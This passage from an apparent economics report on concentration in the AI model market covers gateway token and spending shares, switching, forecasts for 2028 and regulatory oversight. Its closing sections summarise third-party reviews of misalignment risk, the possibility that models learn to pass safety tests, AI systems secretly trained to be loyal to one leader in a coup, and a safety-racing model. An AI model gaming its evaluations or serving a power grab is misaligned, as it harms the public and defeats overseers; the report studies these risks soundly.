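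The lead among open-weight models also changed. According to the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz, DeepSeek lost its early lead to MiniMax and Moonshot's Kimi models in late 2025 and early 2026, and then new releases from Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek shifted the shares again. He adds that open-weight models still handle only a fraction of all AI use.

Demirer and colleagues describe OpenRouter's main customers as app developers, disproportionately from young companies. Programming made up nearly half of recent tokens, and roleplay, in which people chat with fictional characters, about 15%. Large companies usually buy directly from a model developer or through the cloud provider they already use. OpenRouter charges a 5.5% fee on the credits customers buy, so people who have settled on one model have less reason to use it than those who want to try many models and switch often.

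OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. It processed a little over 100 trillion tokens in all of 2025, while Microsoft's Azure cloud processed 100 trillion in the second quarter alone. But Azure's figures cannot be used to compare developers' market shares, because OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones it offered in the period studied.

Usage data differ on how quickly customers move to new models. Datadog sells software that companies use to monitor their applications. Its *State of AI Engineering* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o was still the most common model in its customers' requests in March 2026, almost two years after the model's release. On Vercel's gateway, however, models have a half-life of six weeks and most traffic goes to models less than two months old, according to Cawley's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026).

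Both can be true because Datadog counted requests, and an old program that sends thousands of short questions to GPT-4o adds many requests but few tokens. On Vercel's gateway in April, requests in which a model used a tool, such as a search engine or a database, made up 22% of requests but 59% of tokens, so on average each used about five times as many tokens as other requests. Companies that buy monitoring software may also have older applications that nobody has had a reason to change.

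### Consumers, businesses and revenue

Most people use AI through chat apps such as ChatGPT, and data from gateways and routers include almost none of that use. Users of these apps pay a monthly fee or nothing, so their spending does not rise with the number of tokens they use. Two apps with the same number of users could have very different shares of revenue if one has many more subscribers.

Gateway data do include consumer products that other companies build on these models. Vercel's data for April show that Google processed 28% of the tokens in consumer applications, OpenAI 15% and Anthropic 7%, but Anthropic received 26% of the spending, OpenAI 18% and Google 15%. Shares can also change quickly. Google's share of the tokens used by personal assistants was 57% in June and fell by more than half in July, while DeepSeek's more than tripled.

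Payment records avoid some of the problems with using tokens to measure business use of AI. Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software to companies, can see which AI suppliers its customers pay. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that the share of Ramp's AI-buying customers that paid for a model-serving platform, the main way to rent open-weight models, rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July. Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated.

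Ramp's figure differs sharply from the 36% share of tokens on Vercel's gateway in the same month, but the two measure different things. Ramp counts each company once, regardless of how much it spends, and a company that rents DeepSeek through Amazon's cloud would probably not appear as a customer of a model-serving platform. Most of the difference is still probably real. A few customers with very heavy use can produce a large token share, and Vercel found in June that only about one in eight of its enterprise customers used an open-weight model in production.

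Surveys are the other common source on business use. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that companies' spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. A survey can include companies that don't use a gateway, but its results depend on which companies the investor asks and how well respondents know their employers' bills.

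Company accounts are the strongest evidence. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing covered in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Quarter-over-quarter growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, which implies revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter and less than $5 billion in the first. Anthropic had reason to look strong because it filed the figures shortly before its stock-market listing, but misstating revenue to investors is illegal.

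But the $17 billion is a total, and a market share also requires comparable figures for every rival. These are hard to obtain for companies like Google, which sells its models alongside cloud computing, advertising and office software. Revenue also doesn't measure how widely people use open-weight models, since much of the money goes to the companies that host them. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all existing measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". He relies mainly on three hosting start-ups, Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI, because he has not seen the big cloud companies separate open-weight use from the rest.

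| Figures from | What they count | What they miss | Producer's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du | Estimated shares of the whole market | Actual sales | University researcher, no evident stake |
| Vercel | Tokens, and spending at list prices | Chat apps, direct purchases, discounts | Sells a gateway, which is worth more to customers who use several developers |
| OpenRouter | Tokens | Chat apps and most large companies | Earns a fee on what customers spend |
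| Datadog | Requests | The size of each request | Sells monitoring for complicated AI systems |
| Ramp | Businesses that pay each type of supplier | How much each business uses | Sells cards and expense software |
| Menlo Ventures | Survey estimates of business spending | Consumers | Owns part of Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Its own revenue | Its rivals' revenue | Was about to sell shares |

### Price response, switching and multihoming

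Market shares show what customers bought, but a forecaster also needs to know how easily they would switch. Gateway totals are a poor guide to this. On Vercel's gateway, token use grew 20% in May, when the average price per token rose almost 20%, and 59% in July, when the average price fell 13.6%. Demand was growing so fast for other reasons that the effect of price can't be isolated.

Demirer and colleagues got around this by comparing hosts of the same model. Hosts' prices change from day to day, so they could see how the number of tokens a host sold changed when its price did. Their preliminary estimate of the price elasticity is just above 1. If it is 1.1, a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens and earns about 1% more revenue.

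Some of those extra tokens come from customers who would otherwise have used a different host, so a price cut by every host at once would raise total use by less. So in the short run, cheaper tokens probably do not raise total spending. Over several years they could, if lower prices lead companies to build applications they could not have afforded before.

The estimate is surprisingly low for hosts that offer identical weights. A host that could raise its price by 10% and lose only about 10% of its tokens would keep nearly all its revenue and free up chips. Hosts would then have little reason to compete on price, yet they often change the prices of open-weight models. A likely reason for the low estimate is that customers take weeks rather than days to react, in which case the true elasticity is higher. The estimate may also be too low because hosts raise prices when demand is strong, a problem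 that Demirer and colleagues say they could not fully remove.

Customers care about much more than price. Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025 open-weight models were 87% cheaper than closed models of the same measured ability, yet closed models still processed most of the tokens. (In the regression of log price, the coefficient was −2.00, which multiplies the price by e^−2, or about 0.135.) Either the tests missed something that customers valued, or customers were wary of open-weight models' privacy, support or reputation. Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway has since grown so much that at least some of those doubts have probably faded.

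Most use does not require the best model. Demirer and colleagues scored models from 0 to 1 on a combined index of tests, and the best model in December 2025 scored above 0.7. Nine-tenths of the tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or below. The models used averaged 0.51 among programmers and 0.32 among translators. Tunguz similarly found in 2026 that 84% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models behind the state of the art. The six models that handled most of those tokens reached about 77% of the best models' performance at 2.5% of the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

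A new model often takes customers from its own predecessor. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mostly replaced older ones on OpenRouter. But Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 grew without drawing much use away from any other model at first, so they probably served new work. Vercel saw the same thing with Kimi K3, which barely reduced the use of Moonshot's older models. A developer's sales can therefore grow quickly without a rival's sales shrinking.

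Evidence on multihoming (using several suppliers) seems contradictory. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of Azure customers using more than one model rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. But most of these multi-model customers still sent more than 90% of their tokens to a single model. Vercel found that teams making at least 10 million requests a month used 35 models on average.

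Vercel's definition explains part of the difference. It counted a model as in regular use if a team sent it at least 100 requests in the month, which for a team of that size is one request in 100,000. A team could be counted as using 35 models while sending nearly all its requests to one. On Azure, nearly all of the widely used models were OpenAI's, so a customer with two models usually still had one supplier. The Azure figures are therefore weak evidence of how readily customers would leave OpenAI.

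Switching became common on Vercel's gateway. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July 2026, three in five moved at least a quarter of their use to different models between the two months. But Vercel's customers can change models by editing one line of code, which is much easier than replacing a model that a company has built its product around.

### How often the leader changed

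The lead changes hands fastest when models are ranked by ability. According to Demirer and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each held first place for about a year, but the lead changed hands more often from April 2024. In *The AI Colander*, Tunguz estimates that a model stays at the top for 41 days on average, which means about nine changes a year. He also estimates that models keep between just under 10% and about 40% of their new customers after five months, while ordinary business software keeps roughly 90%.

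Individual models lose customers almost as quickly. The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of all tokens, up from about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February.

Developers keep their position longer than individual models do, because many customers who leave a model move to the same company's next one. Even so, Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025. Anthropic reached 50% of tokens early in the year and Google just over 40% by the middle, before xAI took first place in late summer. On Vercel's gateway, Google led with 38% of tokens in April 2026 but was fourth by July, while DeepSeek rose from under 1% to second place. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that DeepSeek made most of that jump in one month, and that it had 17% of tokens but only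 about 1% of spending in May.

Anthropic led in spending throughout Vercel's data, with more than 60% of the total in every month measured up to July 2026. OpenAI probably kept its lead in Du's series too. If any company had overtaken OpenAI's 34% share by early 2026, those two companies alone would have contributed more than 2,300 points to the HHI, but Du's total was 2,086.

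## How the AI forecasts look in light of the media record

Anthropic leads in spending while DeepSeek gains in tokens, so both groups of AI forecasters can claim support from the same market, much as Anderson and Elberse did with Rhapsody's data. Four questions would have exposed most of the weak media forecasts early: whether the forecaster named a layer, whether they named a measure, whether they extended a trend beyond the data, and whether they treated market structure separately from who would win.

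### The four tests applied

| Forecast | Named a layer | Named a measure | Stayed close to the data | Kept structure apart from the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Vipra: few firms at the frontier | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Azoulay and colleagues: few firms control models | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Google engineer, 2023: no developer has a moat | Partly | No | No | No |
| Grogan: models are already a commodity | Yes | No | No | Yes |
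| Matsuoka: five scenarios for 2030 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

AI forecasters have done better than the media forecasters at specifying which layer of the market they mean. Vipra and Korinek wrote about producers of the leading models, and Azoulay and colleagues separated models from the applications that run on them. The Google engineer was less careful, because he assumed that developers would lose their customers if free models were nearly as good. A developer can lose its lead in models and still keep its customers through a popular application. ChatGPT, for example, has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue.

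Most of them failed on measurement. "A few firms" and "a commodity" are not quantities, and the HHI for AI models can take almost any value depending on what the shares count:

| What the shares count | HHI |
|---|---|
| Business relationships in the supply chain | about 360 |
| Frontier models, by developer, 2025 | about 490 |
| Du's estimated market shares, early 2026 | 2,086 |
| Spending on Vercel's gateway, July 2026 | above 4,200 |
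| Frontier models, by the developer's country, 2026 | about 5,540 |

The lowest figure comes from *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which counts links between companies and notes that weighting them by revenue would probably give a higher result. The figures by developer and by country come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the supply chain. The country index rose from about 2,980 in 2023, while Du's index for companies fell by more than half. The 2026 country figure is provisional because it rests on only 23 models, but the two trends show that power can become more concentrated in two countries while it spreads among companies.

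Both groups of forecasters extended trends. In *Neural Network Effects*, a 2024 summary for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek reported that the computing power used to train frontier models had grown 4.1-fold a year for 15 years, and expected this to continue for at least another three to five. That growth would multiply computing power 69-fold in three years and about 1,160-fold in five. His forecast also depends on another trend reversing. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), the number of developers offering the best available performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years.

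Grogan drew a conclusion about the whole industry from the cost of one company's final training run. Matsuoka was more cautious. In July 2026 he argued that companies had begun economising on tokens that spring, so earlier forecasts should count as upper limits until two quarters of newer data arrived. But his results also depend on extending a trend. To fill the planned data centres, token use must grow 1.6-fold a year if memory traffic per token falls 15% a year, and 2.4-fold if it falls 45%.

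As with the songs in Music Lab, the AI market's concentration has been easier to forecast than its winners. Besanson put Anthropic's share of business use through direct access to models at 32% in 2026, up from about 12% in 2023, with OpenAI at 25% and Google at 20%. Someone who forecast in 2023 that three firms would dominate that market, with OpenAI in the lead, was about right on the concentration but wrong on the leader. The Google engineer expected a loose community of open-source developers to beat the large companies. Open-weight models did spread, but through companies, mostly Chinese ones. Their share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 66% in July 2026.

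### Where songs and AI models differ

**A better model can replace an older one.** A new song rarely makes an old one useless, so music catalogues keep growing. On Vercel's gateway, a model loses half its use in about six weeks. OpenRouter offered about 650 models in December 2025, while Luminate counted 253 million tracks. This difference pushes use towards a few models at any moment.

Differences in quality concentrate a market more strongly when customers agree about which products are better. Economists call a market vertically differentiated if everyone ranks the products the same way, and horizontally differentiated if people rank them differently. Rosen's superstar effect depends on vertical differentiation. Demirer and colleagues found signs of both kinds among AI models, with different favourites for programming and for marketing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the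 podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that models even differ in which kinds of coding they do well, though his company sells such models. Because models are replaced quickly, the leading developer also has to win its customers again every few months, so use concentrates more among models than among developers.

**Running a model uses scarce chips.** A streaming service can play a song to one more listener for almost nothing, and the song never sells out. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory, so Matsuoka measured the cost of serving in dollars per petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data moved. Here is his comparison for 2026:

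| | New Nvidia GB300 | Old H100, already paid off |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour | $2.75, mostly the purchase price spread over four years | $0.32, for electricity and operations |
| Data moved per hour | 15.8 petabytes | 6.0 petabytes |
| Cost per petabyte | 17.4 cents | 5.4 cents |

The newcomer's costs are 3.2 times as high, which favours companies that already own chips. Larger hosts also have an advantage because they can fill quiet periods with work from their many customers. A serving study that Matsuoka cites found that the same H100 hardware could produce a million tokens for anywhere from $0.21 to $15.25, depending largely on how busy customers kept it. Both effects push towards concentration among hosts.

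But an owner who uses an old chip gives up the rent someone else would pay for it. Anthropic leases more than 200,000 chips from xAI for about $1.25 billion a month, or up to $8.60 per chip per hour, which includes the building that houses them. At such rents, owners of old chips earn high profits instead of driving prices down, and newcomers can survive.

Limited computing capacity tends to reduce concentration in the short run, because customers whom the leader cannot serve go elsewhere, as Moonshot's did when it paused subscriptions. Over several years, it may increase concentration. Developers have to order capacity a year or two ahead. A developer that orders two years ahead and expects sales to double every year will pay for twice the chips it needs if the growth comes a year late. Amodei said that even a slight miscalculation could ruin his company, according to Fortune (2026). A company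 with other income, such as Google, can survive a mistake that would bankrupt a specialist AI developer.

**Rivals can imitate a model by distillation.** Piracy copies a song exactly but doesn't create a new record company, whereas distillation helps create new developers, whose models are usually somewhat weaker than the original. This pushes against concentration among developers behind the frontier.

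Competition from open-weight models can also cut the leader's profits without changing anyone's market share. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) explains this through bargaining. Suppose a job is worth $10 to a customer if a closed model does it and $8 if an open-weight model does it, and the open-weight model costs $1. The customer can gain $7 by using the open-weight model, so the closed developer can charge at most $3. The customer stays and the HHI does not change, but the closed developer's maximum price has fallen from $10 to $3. If the open-weight model does the job so badly that its work is worth only $2, the closed developer can still charge up to $9.

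Prices in 2026 suggest that many customers are in the second position for their hardest work. In late May, Anthropic had about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens and 42% of the revenue, although customers could have used far cheaper models on the same account.

**Frontier training keeps getting more expensive.** By Grogan's figures, training OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and training GPT-4.5 cost $500 million in 2025, a rise of almost fivefold a year. Recording a song, by contrast, became cheaper while the major labels were losing share. Rising training costs are the strongest push towards concentration among frontier developers. Meanwhile, matching an older model gets cheaper, which lets more developers enter behind them. Weeds's model, in which cheaper entry at the bottom leaves a few big-budget titles at the top, may therefore fit AI better than it fitted music.

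### Cloud computing, smartphones, search and railways

Forecasters have compared AI with several other industries, and the choice of comparison largely determines the forecast.

| Comparison | What it would predict for AI models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Search and social media | One dominant firm after an early contest | One user gains little when another joins |
| Smartphones | Two or so developers that set terms for application makers | An application maker can often change models by editing one line of code |
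| Cloud computing | Three or four developers with steady profits | Cloud customers find it costly to leave |
| Advanced chip manufacturing | Nearly all frontier production in one firm | Several developers remain at the frontier |
| Railways, telecoms and airlines | Competition, heavy investment and thin profits | Developers can also sell applications |

The OECD shares Korinek's worry that AI will repeat the history of search and social media. The technology analyst Benedict Evans objects that AI models have nothing like the network effects that made market share self-reinforcing for Windows or Google Search. In *How will OpenAI compete?* (2026), he allows that this could change if models began to learn continuously from their users. Continuous learning is therefore worth watching for, since it would make the comparison with search much more apt.

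Amodei prefers to compare the AI market to cloud computing. He expects three or four developers because entry is so expensive, and he argues that if cloud companies make money from nearly identical services, developers of more distinctive models should too. The three largest cloud companies hold 63% of their market, according to *Artificial Intelligence*. But in their 2026 essay *Up the Stack*, the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapur instead attribute the cloud companies' profits to customers signing long commitments, paying fees to move their data out and building their systems around one provider's tools. If Narayanan and Kapur are right, high entry costs alone will not protect AI developers' profits.

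Some Vercel teams moved a quarter or more of their use to different models within a month, which suggests that switching is easy. But Anthropic's high prices suggest that customers still see important differences between models.

Narayanan and Kapur studied six capital-intensive industries and found that the companies that built railways, power grids, telecoms networks and airlines rarely kept much of the value they created. During the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed and investors lost about $2 trillion. They calculate that if the AI industry invests $4 trillion to $8 trillion and must recover it over five years at a 5% net margin, it needs revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year.

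They therefore expect developers to sell applications and "digital workers" that are harder to replace than a model. They forecast competition among models and possible lock-in to the products built on them. This forecast depends on which industries they chose and why profits there were thin. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar attributes the thin profits in railways, electricity and telecoms mainly to regulation. Chip manufacturing, one of their two exceptions, resembles AI in the rising cost of staying at the frontier, and one firm, TSMC, now has a near-monopoly on the most advanced production.

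### Three forecasts for the end of 2028

**A few firms dominate** if the most valuable work keeps requiring the newest model and the capability lag widens. Rising training costs could lead to this by forcing weaker developers out. AI that does AI research could lead to it faster if the leading developer keeps its best model private. Amodei raised the opposite possibility, that nobody will have a lasting advantage if models that can build other models become widely available. The outcome depends on whether developers sell such models or keep them in-house.

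**Models become a commodity** if open-weight developers also close the gap on long tasks and someone keeps paying to train their models. Customers would then choose mainly on price. An early sign would be a cut of more than 30% in the prices of flagship closed models. Matsuoka treats such a cut as a reason to halt investment in a new chip venture.

**Spending concentrates while near-frontier weights spread** if customers choose models according to what their work is worth. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* presents an economic model in which low-value users move to cheap open-weight models, high-value users stay with premium ones, and the closed developer cuts prices for those in between. Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026), in *Dream Machine*, expect a similar market by 2031, with a few large suppliers, open-weight models in the long tail and new companies at the top.

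The table gives a range for each forecast, to compare with averages for the last quarter of 2028.

| Sign and latest value | A few firms dominate | Models become a commodity | Spending concentrates, weights spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight share of spending on Vercel's gateway (14%, August 2026) | Under 5% | Over 50% | 10% to 35% |
| Open-weight share of tokens on the same gateway (over 70%, October 2026) | Under 30% | Over 60% | Over 60% |
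| Capability lag on Epoch AI's general index (4 months, early 2026) | Over 12 months | Under 2 months | 3 to 9 months |
| Four largest developers' share of the market (about 81%, early 2026, Du) | Over 90% | Under 60% | 70% to 90% |
| Price of closed models compared with open-weight models of equal measured ability (about 10 times, late 2025) | Over 4 times | Under 2 times | Over 4 times |
| Developers offering the best performance at some price (8, April 2026, OECD) | 3 or fewer | 6 or more | 6 or more |

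A value outside a forecast's range counts against that forecast. Five or six of the six signs would be strong support, and three or fewer would be a failure. The cut-offs are judgements, but fixing them now prevents the kind of argument Anderson and Elberse had over where the head of the market ended. None of the signs depends on which company leads.

All six of the latest values fall in the right-hand column, so the market already combines spending concentrated in a few developers with widespread open weights. That is weaker evidence about 2028 than it may seem. The open-weight share of spending on Vercel's gateway rose from just under 4% in June 2026 to 14% in August, about five percentage points a month. At that rate, the share would pass 50% in the spring of 2027, which would point to a commodity market. But two months of data from one gateway, which may also have changed its counting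 method, are too little to extrapolate that far.

Gateway figures could also become less informative. If the leading developers sell more through their own applications, as Narayanan and Kapur expect, closed models' share of gateway spending would fall even as those developers earned more. Company accounts would then be the better guide to concentration, if they report revenue from AI models and applications separately from other revenue.

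## What each market structure means for oversight

The three forecasts for 2028 differ in how many organisations an overseer would have to reach. That number mattered a lot in digital media, where regulators sometimes faced one company and sometimes millions of scattered users.

### What large distributors let regulators do

Napster, the first popular service for swapping songs online, kept a central index of its users' files. In 2001 an American court ordered it to block copyrighted songs, and it shut down within months. The file-sharing networks that followed had no central index to switch off, so the record industry went after their users, suing about 35,000 people between 2003 and 2008. It then gave up the campaign, though file sharing was still widespread.

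Copyright holders did better against large websites. Under an American law of 1998, a site escapes liability for its users' uploads if it promptly removes infringing files when a rights holder complains, a system called notice and takedown. YouTube went further by automating enforcement with Content ID, which compares uploads with files that rights holders supply. YouTube's copyright report for the first half of 2021 counts more than 720 million automated claims. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million of them and won 60% of the disputes. One company thus enforced copyright on a scale no court could match, and it made at least 2.2 million mistakes in six months, probably more, since many uploaders never dispute a claim.

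The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on services based on their size. A service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess and reduce the risks it creates for society, pay for an independent audit and give researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), the Commission has designated 28 services, few enough for one regulator to know each of them.

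Enforcement has been uneven. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case against TikTok Lite, an app that paid people to watch videos, and TikTok withdrew the reward scheme from the EU within 105 days. The Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and refusing data to researchers. Those were the simpler charges, and the Commission was still investigating how X handled illegal content. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the decisions that set Meta's and TikTok's supervision fees, because the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure.

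ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot on the list on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated it a very large search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million EU users, three and a half times the threshold, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. OpenAI had reported 120.4 million users in October 2025, so the Commission took about ten months to act on a published number. The extra duties, which apply only from January 2027, cover risks such as illegal content, harm to minors and threats to elections and public security. The search function does not include businesses' use of OpenAI's models through their own software.

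### The developers that AI laws reach

AI laws put their heaviest duties on developers of the largest models, which they identify mainly by the computing power used in training, measured in arithmetic operations.

| Law | Whom the main duties cover | What those developers must do | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, protect the weights | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
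| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if their revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same developers as SB 53 | Similar duties, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

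OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the obvious candidates under the two state laws. Alibaba and ByteDance easily pass the revenue test, but neither publishes enough about its training to show whether it meets the other test. California can therefore concentrate on perhaps five to ten companies. Its fines are small for companies of that size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes.

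The number of AI models above a fixed training-compute threshold grows quickly. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 above the EU's threshold by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above the American threshold. It also estimates that a moving threshold, set to include every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run, would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year. Choosing between fixed and moving thresholds resembles choosing between absolute and relative share. A fixed threshold eventually covers ordinary models, while a moving one stops covering a model once large enough models appear, even though the older model is no less dangerous.

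Compute thresholds also miss some capable models. Epoch AI estimated that training DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU's threshold, yet R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science. This will happen more often as training becomes more efficient. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of a given ability halves every eight months. If the computing power needed fell at that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations would need only 10^25 after about 27 months. Computing needs actually fall more slowly, because part of the drop in cost comes from cheaper chips. The Commission can designate a model below its threshold on other grounds, but it has to notice the model first.

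Most people who adapt an existing model also avoid a developer's duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they take on those duties for the model only if they use more than a third of the computing power of the original training. For a model at the EU's systemic-risk threshold, a third is about as much computing power as DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch.

How much of the market these rules cover depends on the measure. On Vercel's gateway in August 2026, closed models had 86% of spending but only 44% of tokens. A regulator who could reach all closed developers but no others would have high oversight leverage measured by spending and much less measured by tokens.

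### Evidence that comes from the companies

When there are only a few developers, it is practical to inspect them all. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did something close to this in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a single pilot exercise on the risks from AI agents inside four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Inspectors still depend on what the companies show them. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to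 do such harm. They gave less weight to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reassurance is temporary because each new model is more capable than the last. Jurkovic and colleagues had also seen the private version of Anthropic's report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company monitored its models less well than outsiders would conclude. They worked from that one document. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions.

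Anthropic then gave METR more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026, in Japanese) reports that from 15 October six METR staff could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company could not veto their published risk analysis. But it could still remove confidential facts. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from other AI developers. Rivalry between developers therefore reduces what the public can check. A monopolist would have less reason to redact, but an inspector would have no other company to compare it with.

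In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models carried low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk. METR has thus repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reasoning while broadly accepting its conclusions, and outsiders do not have enough information to judge whether METR accepted them too easily.

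Before the wider access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR has too few staff, shares a research centre with some AI company employees, and has no power over Anthropic that the company cannot withdraw. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. A law could give evaluators the same protection, but they would still lack a standard like the one auditors use to check accounts. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. Companies cite tests of their models' behaviour, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

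### Capture and concentrated power

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups are better at winning favours. Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $20 million and a weaker rule would be worth $100 million to an industry. If the industry has four equal firms, each would gain $25 million, so any one of them could profitably pay for the whole campaign. If it has fifty, each would gain $2 million and would rather let another firm pay.

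Anthropic's record shows how hard capture is to recognise. In a reply reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei wrote that the company had played a key role in SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version, at a time when AI regulation was unpopular. Such lobbying runs against the industry's apparent interest. But Anthropic also shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger than a competing bill in some ways and weaker in others, and was not sure it was better than no new federal law. Legislators need technical advice from the few companies that understand frontier models, so they would probably hear from those companies whatever their motives.

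Even if regulators were perfectly honest, AI could also help a small group seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that seizing power has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that replace those people could be loyal to one leader, either openly or because of instructions secretly added during training. The argument applies even without a monopoly, if a small group has sole access to much stronger systems than anyone else has. Models that anyone can run give some protection, as do several developers of similar strength, because each developer can expose or resist the others. A regulator that prefers a market with few companies gives up part of that protection, and a government that can direct every important developer could itself abuse that power.

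### Safety among close rivals

Several strong developers also have reasons to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, is the best-known analysis, and it models several teams racing to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. If the winner's safety level is s, the chance of disaster is 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures how much the team dislikes losing to that rival.

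Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking pays when:

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, where Δ is its lead. With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. With the same lead and an e of 1, the chance is 80%.

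More teams usually means a smaller lead. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). With e at 1:

| Number of teams | Average lead | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 90% |

The percentages mean little, because they depend on how much safety slows a team compared with differences in skill. The useful result is that the danger depends on the size of the lead. In this model, two evenly matched developers are more dangerous than ten with one far in front, and neither HHI nor CR4 would show this. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger is greater when teams know more about each other's capabilities, and public leaderboards provide that knowledge.

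The model assumes a race with a single finish line, where the winner gets everything. That may suit a race to AI that improves itself, but it does not fit ordinary sales, where developers release models every few months and customers leave those that misbehave. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the ordinary case. One developer sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The AI model lowers the firms' costs but causes accidents, such as giving customers bad legal advice. Both the developer and the firms can pay for training data that makes accidents rarer.

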